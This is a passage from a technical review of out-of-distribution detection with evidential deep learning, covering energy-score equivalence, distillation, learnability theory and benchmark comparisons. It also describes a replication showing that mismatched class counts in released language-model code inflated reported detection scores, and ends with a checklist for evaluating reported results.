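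The formula does not apply directly to the original EDL network. The formula's λ weights a penalty on all evidence, including evidence for the correct class, whereas Sensoy and colleagues penalise only misleading evidence. They also use the squared error, for which the target has no simple formula. Their loss sets no upper limit on the evidence for a clear image, so the vacuity depends on when training stops. The main objection still applies, because the loss is an average over training examples. Apart from random variation, an average over ten thousand images has the same minimum as one over ten million from the same source.

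### Evidence as an energy score

If the evidence does not measure knowledge, its success in OOD detection needs another explanation. Shen and colleagues find one in an energy-based detector that Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020. It uses the logits of an ordinary classifier to compute an energy for each input:

E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Softmax gives logits of (1, −4, −4) and (11, 6, 6) the same probabilities, but their energies are −1.01 and −11.01. Training adds two terms to the ordinary cross-entropy. One penalises ID inputs with energy above a chosen limit, and the other penalises auxiliary outliers with energy below a second, higher limit.

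If a network uses exp(zₖ) as its Dirichlet parameters, the energy is −log S, so energy and vacuity rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. The training goals also match. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, an evidential loss with outliers corresponds roughly to an energy limit of −log 100 = −4.6 for ID inputs and −log 10 = −2.3 for outliers. Without OOD training examples, only the ID limit remains. Shen and colleagues conclude that EDL is better understood as an energy-based OOD detector, with the Dirichlet distribution added for convenience.

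Two experiments support their reading. In the first, they replaced the KL divergence with the squared error between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of the target. This loss has no statistical interpretation in terms of evidence, yet the networks detected OOD images about as well as they did with the KL divergence.

The second experiment lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10. Smaller values always improved the average AUROC over four OOD datasets. Over this range, the target strength for ID images rises from 20 to 10,010, and the target vacuity falls from 0.5 to 0.001. Lowering λ therefore improved detection by raising the evidence target for every training image, with no change in the amount of data. Choosing λ by this test would also mean using OOD data for tuning.

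Jürgens and colleagues make a related point in defence of EDL as a detector. OOD detection only requires higher uncertainty for OOD inputs than for ID ones, so the values need no absolute meaning. For example, halving every vacuity would leave the AUROC unchanged. They suggest that the scores may act as estimates of density in feature space, but say this hypothesis needs more research.

### How the methods compare on images

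Shen and colleagues compared several evidential methods using the same base networks and averaged the results over five runs. Each OOD dataset had 10,000 images, the same number as the ID test set. The table gives AUROCs with the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution as the score. Belief Matching uses the expected cross-entropy with a penalty on all evidence. The distilled ensemble is a single network trained to imitate many others.

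| Method | CIFAR-10: house numbers | CIFAR-10: Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100: house numbers | CIFAR-100: Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 0.970 | 0.877 | 0.685 | 0.702 |
| Standard EDL | 0.965 | 0.869 | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| PostNet | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.794 | 0.720 |
| NatPN | 0.670 | 0.546 | 0.647 | 0.496 |
| Prior Network (reverse KL) | 0.776 | 0.774 | 0.743 | 0.631 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.969 | 0.871 | 0.820 | 0.832 |

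Neither density-based evidence nor auxiliary outliers had a clear advantage. PostNet did better than Belief Matching on CIFAR-100 but slightly worse on CIFAR-10, and NatPN did poorly throughout. NatPN's result depended heavily on the uncertainty score. Switching from entropy to mutual information lowered its AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 from 0.670 to 0.178, far below chance.

The Prior Network's results reflect the difficulty of training it more than the value of outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its AUROC on new images from Tiny ImageNet was only 0.631, even though its training outliers came from that dataset. With CIFAR-10, its results were far below those Malinin and Gales had reported. Shen and colleagues trace such discrepancies between papers to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over a group of training images.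 Removing these layers improved the Prior Network's detection. They also saw its loss fluctuate strongly during training, which they attribute to a conflict between fitting the ID data and fitting the outliers.

The distilled ensemble was clearly best on CIFAR-100 but only level with Belief Matching on CIFAR-10. Part of its lead on CIFAR-100 may come from better classification, since its accuracy there was 65%, compared with 63% for standard EDL and 54% for Belief Matching. The fourth OOD dataset consisted of ID images with blur, altered contrast or shuffled pixels. These changes are covariate shifts, though shuffling the pixels may leave nothing for a classifier to recognise. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, standard EDL was at chance on these images, with an AUROC of 0.499, while the distilled ensemble reached 0.734.

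### Distillation and credal sets

Shen and colleagues blame the fixed target on the use of a single trained network. Ensembles get their uncertainty from differences between networks, which a loss on labels cannot provide. Distillation transfers these differences to one network in two stages:

1. Train many ordinary classifiers and record the class probabilities that each one gives every training image.
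2. Train one evidential network to output, for each image, a Dirichlet distribution under which the recorded probabilities are as likely as possible.

This avoids the problem with the coins, because the network learns from several classifiers' probabilities for each image instead of one label. The evidence now depends on how closely the classifiers agree. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifiers give class 1 an average probability of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A Dirichlet distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a strength of 35. If more data reduced the standard deviation to 0.005, the strength would rise to 3,599.

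The classifiers can differ in several ways. The distilled ensemble used 100 networks with different random starting points, and another method used 100 dropout samples from one network. Shen and colleagues propose a third method, bootstrap distillation, which trains each of 100 networks on a random 80% of the training images. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, its AUROC was 0.978 for detecting house numbers and 0.876 for detecting Tiny ImageNet images. They report that it was also among the best on CIFAR-100. Its epistemic uncertainty fell towards zero as the training set grew, unlike that of the other evidential methods they tested.

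The uncertainty values still depend on how the training subsets are drawn. Two random subsets that each contain 80% of the images share most of their images, so networks trained on them differ less than networks trained on fresh data. The variance of a simple average across such subsets is a quarter of its variance across fresh datasets of the original size. The uncertainty of bootstrap distillation therefore changes in the right direction, but its size may not match the reference distribution.

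The method also gives up much of the reduction in computation that made EDL attractive. The final network needs one forward pass, but 100 other networks have to be trained first. Detection improved with more of these networks, especially on CIFAR-100. The method helped less with finding the classifier's own mistakes. With the top probability as the score on CIFAR-100, bootstrap distillation had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for standard EDL and 0.861 for Fisher-EDL, a variant with a modified squared-error loss.

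Caprio and colleagues keep all their PostNets instead of distilling them, and measure epistemic uncertainty using the credal set of the networks' predictions. They use only each network's average class probabilities because they consider the spread of the Dirichlet distribution an unsound measure of epistemic uncertainty. If three networks give class 1 probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, the credal set covers every class 1 probability from 0.6 to 0.75.

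When the uncertainty is low enough, the method outputs a group of labels that should contain the correct one with high probability. This guarantee assumes that the process that generated the data lies within the range the networks describe. In the example, the assumption would be false if the true probability of class 1 were 0.9. Caprio and colleagues point to statistical tests for this assumption. But the guarantee cannot hold for an input from a new class, such as a letter given to networks trained on digits, because no group of digit labels contains the correct one. The method has to decline to classify such inputs.

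### Inputs that do not enter the loss

Distillation fits its target on the training images, and so do the other OOD-free methods. The average training loss has the form

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(α(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where α(xᵢ) stands for the Dirichlet parameters that the network outputs for training input xᵢ, and ℓ includes any penalty on evidence. Only outputs at the N training inputs appear in this sum. Consider two digit classifiers that agree on every training image but give a letter Dirichlet strengths of 11 and 10,000. Their training losses are identical, although the first treats the letter as almost completely unfamiliar and the second as very familiar.

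More ID data would not distinguish the two classifiers. With unlimited data, the sum becomes an average over the ID distribution, and an input that never occurs in that distribution contributes nothing. A validation set of ordinary digits would not help either, because both classifiers would do equally well on it. The target of 1 + ηₖ/λ likewise determines the output only for inputs that occur in the ID data, not for a letter.

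The trained network's output for the letter therefore depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the optimiser. All inputs share the same weights, so training on digits also changes the output for letters, often in a useful way. PostNet adds a further constraint, a certainty budget that limits the total evidence over the feature space. The argument about the loss implies that a low training loss is no evidence that OOD-free detectors will work, but it does not imply that they will fail.

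Shen and colleagues illustrate the difference with three clusters of points on a plane. Belief Matching could not distinguish the area around the clusters from the empty space beyond, while PostNet, NatPN and a Prior Network trained with outliers did better. But neither density estimation nor training with outliers brought a clear gain on images. On a plane, it is fairly easy to estimate density and to surround the data with outliers. On images, feature collapse can undo PostNet's advantage.

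### Evidence far from the training data

For ReLU networks, it is possible to work out what happens to the evidence at great distances. As *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* explains, multiplying an input by a growing factor t eventually gives each logit the form

zₖ = t × vₖ + aₖ

where vₖ is the slope for class k in that direction and aₖ is a constant. Softmax depends on the differences between slopes, which is why its top probability almost always tends to 1. Evidence depends on their signs:

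- If any slope is positive, the evidence for that class grows without limit and the vacuity tends to 0.
- If all slopes are negative, the evidence for every class falls to zero, or towards zero with softplus, and the vacuity tends to 1.

Networks A and B each have three classes and use ReLU evidence. Network A's logits have slopes (2, −1, −1.5) and constants (4, 1, 1.5), while network B's have slopes (−2, −1, −1.5) and constants (8, 1, 1.5). At the training input t = 1, both networks give logits (6, 0, 0), so their losses there are equal. The table is based on both networks staying linear from that point on. It also gives the top probability each network would have with softmax instead.

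| Factor t | Vacuity, A | Softmax top probability, A | Vacuity, B | Softmax top probability, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.995 | 0.33 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.000 | 0.43 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.943 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |

In network B, evidence has an advantage over softmax because it indicates complete ignorance where softmax would indicate certainty, but network A shows that this advantage is not guaranteed. One class with a positive slope is enough to remove it, so the risk grows with the number of classes. If each of ten slopes were independently and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all ten were negative would be 1 in 1,024. Real slopes are not random in this way, but a loss on training inputs does not force them all to be negative.

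*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high on images, because their pixel values are limited. For such inputs, Hein and colleagues propose a training method that lowers confidence on samples from an assumed OOD distribution. Covering that whole distribution would take many samples, so the method searches near each sample for the point where the network is most confident and lowers confidence there. They found the method surprisingly effective, with little effect on ordinary classification. However, the samples are auxiliary outliers, so the method no longer trains without OOD examples.

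### When ID data are enough to learn detection

A more general question in learning theory is whether any method could learn to detect OOD inputs from ID data alone. The learner chooses a detector from a fixed class and succeeds if, given enough ID data, its choice performs nearly as well as the best detector in that class. It must succeed for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

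A small example shows how this can be impossible. Suppose there are only three possible inputs, A, B and C, and all the ID data are B. For every combination of inputs except B alone, the class contains a detector that accepts exactly those inputs. The detector that accepts B and C makes no mistakes if all OOD inputs are A, and the one that accepts A and B makes none if all OOD inputs are C. The training data contain only B in both cases, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. Whichever detector it picks will do worse than the best one in the class for some OOD distribution.

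*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that this problem is general in one setting where ID and OOD inputs do not overlap. Detection is learnable there if and only if the class contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. The example becomes learnable once the class includes the detector that accepts only B. More generally, if there are finitely many possible inputs, the learner can accept exactly those in its training data. It then never accepts an OOD input, and with enough data it accepts nearly all the ID inputs likely to occur.

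This positive result is of little use for images, because a detector that accepts only exact copies of its training images would reject almost every new photograph. A network of fixed size also cannot represent every possible detector, so it does not satisfy the condition. Such a network may still detect OOD inputs well, because the theorem concerns success against every allowed OOD distribution, including ones an operator would never meet.

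In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough in every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount needed can vary from case to case. The learner that accepts only familiar inputs, for example, needs far more data if the ID distribution covers a million inputs than if it covers ten. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no single amount may be enough for all distributions, even if each one needs only a finite amount. They show that several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they provide learning algorithms for every case where detection is learnable. Detection is therefore possible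 in principle in more cases, but an operator who does not know which case applies may not know how much data is enough.

### Whether uncertainty is the right score

A perfectly accurate measure of uncertainty might still be a poor OOD detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty treat uncertain inputs as OOD, while those based on its features treat inputs with distant feature vectors as OOD. Neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution. For example, a digit classifier can be rightly unsure about a hastily written digit, which is ID, and confidently read the letter I, which is OOD, as a 1.

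Li and colleagues describe the resulting errors as irreducible. Suppose a fifth of OOD inputs have the same score distribution as ID inputs because the classifier has learned no feature that separates them. Even if the detector ranks the other OOD inputs perfectly, its AUROC cannot exceed 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Changing the threshold or calibrating the score does not help, because the score contains no information that separates these inputs from ID inputs.

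Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data, better estimates of epistemic uncertainty, Outlier Exposure and combinations of features with logits do not remove this mismatch. This claim is stronger than the objections to EDL, and it also applies to ensembles and distillation. These changes can still improve detection a great deal, as Outlier Exposure did for Hendrycks and colleagues, but Li and colleagues argue that the improved methods still address uncertainty about known classes rather than where the input came from. Density models address the input's origin more directly, but Li and colleagues find fundamental limitations there too.

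How strong this argument is depends on what the detector is for. In new-class detection, low uncertainty for the letter I and high uncertainty for an ambiguous loop are both errors. In failure detection, high uncertainty for the loop is useful even though the loop is an ID input. Uncertainty therefore suits failure detection better, but low uncertainty for the letter I is still a problem, since any digit the classifier assigns to it is wrong.

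## How well detection works, and how it is mismeasured

Published detection scores are hard to compare because researchers test on different data. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD datasets. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, tests about 40 methods on the same datasets. The results and the newest methods tested date from 2023, so the benchmark is better evidence of how the main approaches compare than of the best scores available today.

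### Results on a common benchmark

The table gives AUROCs for six of the methods, averaged over the near-OOD or far-OOD datasets. The CIFAR-10 figures are also averaged over three ResNet-18 training runs. The ImageNet-1K figures come from a single ResNet-50 for each method.

| Method | Type | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | Score only | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
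| Energy | Score only | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| KNN | Score only | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | Score only | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| LogitNorm | Changed training | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.746 | 0.915 |
| Outlier Exposure | Auxiliary outliers | 0.948 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |

The first four methods use an ordinary classifier and differ only in how they compute the score. KNN uses the distance from an input's features to the nearest training features, and ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the score. LogitNorm instead changes the training by normalising the logits, so the network can't become more confident simply by making them all larger.

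No method was best on every dataset. ASH had the highest scores in the table on ImageNet-1K and the lowest on CIFAR-10. Methods that change the training did well on the two CIFAR datasets but generally not on ImageNet, where scores computed from an ordinary classifier did best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated training may need larger models or more time.

Near-OOD detection on ImageNet-1K remained weak. ASH reached an AUROC of 0.782, which means that in more than a fifth of random pairs of one ID and one OOD image, it rated the ID image as more likely to be OOD. Combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the classifier on blends of original and altered images, gave the best result, an AUROC of 0.822 without any OOD training data.

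Auxiliary outliers helped most when they resembled the test data. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers were images from 597 ImageNet classes, chosen to exclude any class in the OOD test sets, but they still look much like Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Outlier Exposure reached a near-OOD AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.803 for the top probability. Its far-OOD AUROC was only 0.814, while G-ODIN, which trains without outliers, reached 0.857. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, Outlier Exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.833 to 0.848 but lowered the far-OOD AUROC from 0.901 to 0.890. These results fit Corbière's finding that the choice of outliers matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier training on the full ImageNet-1K because they could not easily find outliers that did not overlap with the test data.

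None of the 40 methods is evidential, so the benchmark does not show where EDL, PostNet or Prior Networks would rank. The energy score is the closest substitute for vacuity, by the equivalence Shen and colleagues describe, and it did about as well as the top probability on near-OOD images. But it was computed from an ordinary classifier, and evidential training could change the result. The evidential AUROCs in other papers come from different networks and test sets, so they cannot be added to the table.

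The benchmark includes MDS, a relative of DDU that fits Gaussians to the features of each class in an ordinary classifier. MDS had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.842 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.554 on ImageNet-1K. DDU also uses spectral normalisation, which may help, but the result suggests that feature densities may not work as well with a thousand classes as with ten.

More recent results use large pretrained networks. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The basic score measures how well an image matches the best-fitting class name. The method averages this score over several layers, chosen using only unlabelled ID images. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, the average AUROC over four OOD datasets rose from 0.908 to 0.935. It rose from 0.862 to 0.948 on textures but fell from 0.926 to 0.897 on SUN, a set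 of scene photographs.

The 0.935 is not directly comparable with the figures in the table. Only two of the four OOD datasets, iNaturalist and Textures, appear in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test, and both count as far-OOD there. CLIP's training images, like DINOv2's, probably include many of the objects that the test treats as unknown.

### Language models with evidence outputs

Researchers have also applied EDL to language models that answer multiple-choice questions. The prompt contains a question with options labelled A to D, and the model produces a logit for each letter. Softplus turns these logits into evidence, as in an image classifier with four classes. Questions from a different dataset serve as the OOD inputs.

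Standard EDL sets no limit on the evidence for the correct answer, so a model fine-tuned on a small dataset can become overconfident. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, address this with an information bottleneck, and call the method IB-EDL. An information bottleneck trains an intermediate quantity Z to keep information about the correct answer Y and discard other information about the input X. The aim is to maximise

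I(Z, Y) − β × I(Z, X)

where I is mutual information, here a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how strongly the method discards information.

In IB-EDL, Z is the set of logits just before softplus. The model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each logit, then draws the logit from a Gaussian with those values. The loss combines EDL's expected squared error with β times a KL divergence that keeps each Gaussian close to a standard one. For each answer option, this penalty is

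½(μ² + σ² − 1) − log σ

With σ = 1, a mean of 5 gives about 5 units of evidence and a penalty of 12.5, while a mean of 10 gives about 10 units and a penalty of 50. Doubling the evidence therefore quadruples the penalty, even when the evidence is for the correct answer.

The penalty also discourages strongly negative logits. It is lowest at a mean logit of 0, where softplus gives about 0.69 units of evidence, so it does not pull the evidence to zero. If all four options had 0.69 units each, S would be 6.77 and the vacuity 0.59. As with the all-class penalty of Tang and colleagues, a detector can still rank inputs by vacuity, but the value can no longer be taken literally.

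Li, Rügamer and colleagues applied the bottleneck to the logits instead of an internal layer, which earlier methods used. They chose the logits because each answer's probability can be computed exactly from them, while using an internal layer requires an approximation that can invalidate the training objective. The change adds less than 2% to the computation.

The published OOD results were strong. On Llama3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, IB-EDL's vacuity had an AUROC of 0.855 to 0.948 across the datasets. Using the top probability as the score gave an AUROC of 0.881 to 0.892.

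### Four-option questions scored as if they had five

McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, tried to reproduce these results by fine-tuning Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, with both the released code and her own implementation. Only the released code gave AUROCs close to the published ones. She then found that the released code used four classes for the ID questions and five for the OOD questions in the main tests.

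Two of the OOD datasets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, contain school science questions. McNamara counted 7,787 questions in the two sets, of which 7,750 had four options, 22 had three and 15 had five. The third dataset, CommonsenseQA, has five options per question, so its scores are not comparable with those of a four-option ID dataset.

Vacuity is the number of classes K divided by the Dirichlet strength S, so adding classes raises it if S stays the same. With S at 8, a question's vacuity is 4/8 = 0.5 with four classes and 5/8 = 0.625 with five, which makes the question look less familiar.

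This change multiplies every OOD score by 1.25 and leaves the ID scores unchanged. Suppose three ID questions have vacuities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and three OOD questions have 0.42, 0.52 and 0.58. The OOD question has the higher score in five of the nine ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.56. After multiplication, the OOD scores are 0.525, 0.65 and 0.725. The OOD question now has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

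The released code has a slightly different error. It includes the model's evidence for the letter E in S, even though the question has no option E. If E gets no evidence, the example's vacuity becomes 5/(8 + 1) = 0.56. If E gets one unit, the vacuity stays at 5/10 = 0.5. The extra option raises vacuity whenever its Dirichlet parameter is below the average of the other four. A parameter that low is likely for a letter that is never an answer in the fine-tuning data.

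Adding empty classes doesn't change the AUROC if both groups get them. McNamara proves that this changes every vacuity by the same increasing function, so the ranking stays the same. In her test with ARC-Challenge, the AUROC was 0.581 whether both groups had four classes or both had eight, but 0.926 when the ID questions had four and the OOD questions had eight.

The next table gives the vacuity AUROCs from her own implementation. The mathematics questions have four options and come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

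| OOD questions | Standard EDL, mismatched | Standard EDL, matched | IB-EDL, mismatched | IB-EDL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.840 | 0.494 | 0.972 | 0.545 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.859 | 0.581 | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.845 | 0.593 | 0.962 | 0.687 |
| Mathematics | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.939 | 0.723 |

On ARC-Easy, detection that seemed excellent was close to chance. Correcting the released code similarly lowered the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.546 for standard EDL and from 0.961 to 0.596 for IB-EDL. The original code had scored the mathematics questions correctly, and McNamara introduced the mismatch there only to measure its effect.

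The CommonsenseQA correction is less clean than those for ARC and mathematics, because its matched and mismatched columns use different questions. Reducing the options from five to four meant removing the questions whose correct answer was E.

Matched scoring still worked fairly well for detecting the mathematics questions, which differ from elementary science much more than the ARC questions do. Mismatched scoring made IB-EDL appear to detect ARC-Easy better than mathematics, so the error also hid the difference between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs.

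A near-chance AUROC on ARC-Easy is not necessarily a failure. If a model trained on one set of school science questions can answer another, a detector meant to catch the model's errors should accept the second set. When McNamara repeated the experiment with another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, the matched AUROC for standard EDL on ARC-Easy fell to 0.376. Qwen gave the supposedly unfamiliar questions more evidence than the familiar ones, perhaps because the unfamiliar questions were easier.

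IB-EDL's main purpose is to make confidence match accuracy, and these results do not show that it fails at that. In McNamara's implementation, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.8 percentage points for IB-EDL and 4.1 for standard EDL. Accuracy on the OpenBookQA test questions was about 88% with both methods.

### How far the error spreads

The five-option setting seems to come from the code of Laplace-LoRA, an earlier method for fine-tuned language models. McNamara also found it in the code of C-LoRA (2025). She points out that each paper used the same setting for all the methods it compared, so comparisons within a paper are less affected than the absolute scores.

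Comparisons between methods are less affected by the inflation, but they can still change, because its size depends on how much the ID and OOD scores overlap, which differs between methods. On both ARC datasets, IB-EDL stayed ahead of standard EDL after the correction, but its lead on ARC-Easy shrank from 0.132 to 0.051 in McNamara's implementation. With the released code on CommonsenseQA, IB-EDL led 0.941 to 0.873 before the correction and trailed 0.597 to 0.650 after it. Removing questions may explain part of that reversal.

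Her matched results do not show which method detects OOD questions better. She trained each method only once per implementation, and IB-EDL's AUROC on mathematics was 0.723 in her implementation but 0.865 with the released code. That difference is larger than most differences between the two methods.

The AUROC of the top-probability score can be inflated too. In the released code, the extra option takes a share of the probability, so the top probability falls for every OOD question. With this score, IB-EDL's AUROC on ARC-Easy fell from 0.933 to 0.595 after the correction. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, log K, a common adjustment for different numbers of classes, did not fix the problem. The normalised entropy's AUROC on ARC-Easy was still 0.906 with the extra option, compared with 0.595 without it.

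Other experiments may have a related problem. McNamara gives the example of Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), who trained a language model on a two-class dataset of Amazon reviews and used the ten-class Yahoo Answers dataset as OOD data. Entropy can reach 0.69 with two classes and 2.30 with ten, so some of the difference in uncertainty may come from the number of classes rather than from unfamiliar text.

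Image classifiers mostly avoid this error because they have a fixed number of outputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier outputs ten evidence values for every image, whether the image comes from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The image results in earlier sections therefore don't need this correction, though they can have other measurement problems.

### Test data that distort the result

Some OOD test sets contain images of known classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because their content overlapped with CIFAR, and 1,305 from Places365. If such images stay in the test, a good detector loses points for accepting them. If they make up a tenth of the OOD images and have the same distribution of scores as ID images, a detector that identifies every new class perfectly has an AUROC of only 0.95, while one that merely recognises the style of the OOD dataset could score 1.

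Overlap between training outliers and test data has the opposite effect. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both the training outliers and the OOD test sets. Methods trained on these outliers could learn to recognise the test classes directly, which is ordinary classification. Version 1.5 separates the classes.

Easy dataset pairs also raise scores. A popular test is to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, but a detector can do this using differences in colour, texture and layout as well as content. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, standard EDL used the same CIFAR-10 classifiers for both tests, and its AUROC was almost 0.10 higher on house numbers than on Tiny ImageNet.

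A detector may even respond to image preprocessing. Zhang and colleagues exclude two popular datasets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because the resizing left obvious artefacts that make the OOD images easy to identify regardless of their content.

Deliberately difficult test sets can also be unfair to particular scores. ImageNet-O contains images selected because a ResNet-50 gave them high top probabilities, so the top probability is at a disadvantage as a detection score when the network is a ResNet-50. DDU's lead over softmax entropy on ImageNet-O is therefore weaker evidence that DDU detects better, since entropy is calculated from the same softmax probabilities.

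### Different scores and moving thresholds

Two papers can report different AUROCs for the same network because they use different uncertainty scores. McNamara computed three scores for each model. For IB-EDL in her implementation, with matched scoring on mathematics questions, the AUROC was 0.723 using vacuity, 0.870 using the top probability and 0.874 using normalised entropy. For standard EDL, the three AUROCs differed by less than 0.01. Standard EDL therefore led IB-EDL by 0.175 using vacuity but by only 0.021 using the top probability.

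The choice of uncertainty measure can matter even more on images. For example, NatPN's AUROC fell far below chance when Shen and colleagues switched from entropy to mutual information.

A good AUROC does not ensure that a fixed threshold will keep working. For example, if three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and three OOD inputs score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.65 accepts all the ID inputs and flags two of the OOD ones. If a new camera then raises every score by 0.1, the ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.78, but the detector now flags one of the three ID inputs. The operator would have to reset the threshold using images from the new camera.

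In practice, changed conditions can affect the ranking too. Zhang and colleagues expanded the ImageNet-1K test with ID images that were artificially damaged, in unusual styles or collected differently. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 0.10. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups during training, had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. The best score in this test was 0.697, from AugMix combined with SHE, a method that compares an input's features with a template for each class.

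Many of these flags would be correct in failure detection, because the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 76% on the original test images to 54% when the altered ones were included.

### Checks for a reported result

A reader can find most of these problems by checking a few details in the paper or its code:

- **The dataset pair.** Look for near-OOD results as well as far-OOD ones, and check whether the researchers removed images of known classes from the OOD set. An average over several datasets can hide a failure on one of them.
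- **Uses of OOD data.** Check training, tuning, the choice of score and the choice of layer. For a pretrained network, also consider whether its original training data included the supposedly unknown classes.
- **The number of classes.** K should be the same for the ID and OOD inputs and match the real number of answer options. McNamara recommends reporting both values and treating a vacuity comparison with different values as uninterpretable.
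- **The score and the baseline.** All methods should use the same score, or the paper should report several for each. The top probability of the same network shows whether evidence adds anything.
- **Classification accuracy.** A more accurate classifier often detects OOD inputs better, so a higher AUROC may have little to do with the uncertainty method.
- **Variation between runs.** In the 2023 benchmark, ODIN's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.019 over three runs. A lead of 0.01 from one run means little for a method that varies this much.
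- **The measure.** For AUPR and false-positive rates, check which class counts as positive. AUPR also requires the proportions of ID and OOD inputs. On ARC-Easy, IB-EDL's matched AUPR was 0.207 in McNamara's implementation, where a random detector would get 0.180.
- **The threshold.** Look for the share of ID inputs that the detector flags at a threshold set in advance, including ID inputs from a new camera or another changed condition.
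- **A test with no real difference.** If the code is available, take a second sample of ID inputs and process it as if it were the OOD set. The AUROC should be about 0.5. With the five-option setting, it would have been well above that, although both samples came from the same dataset.
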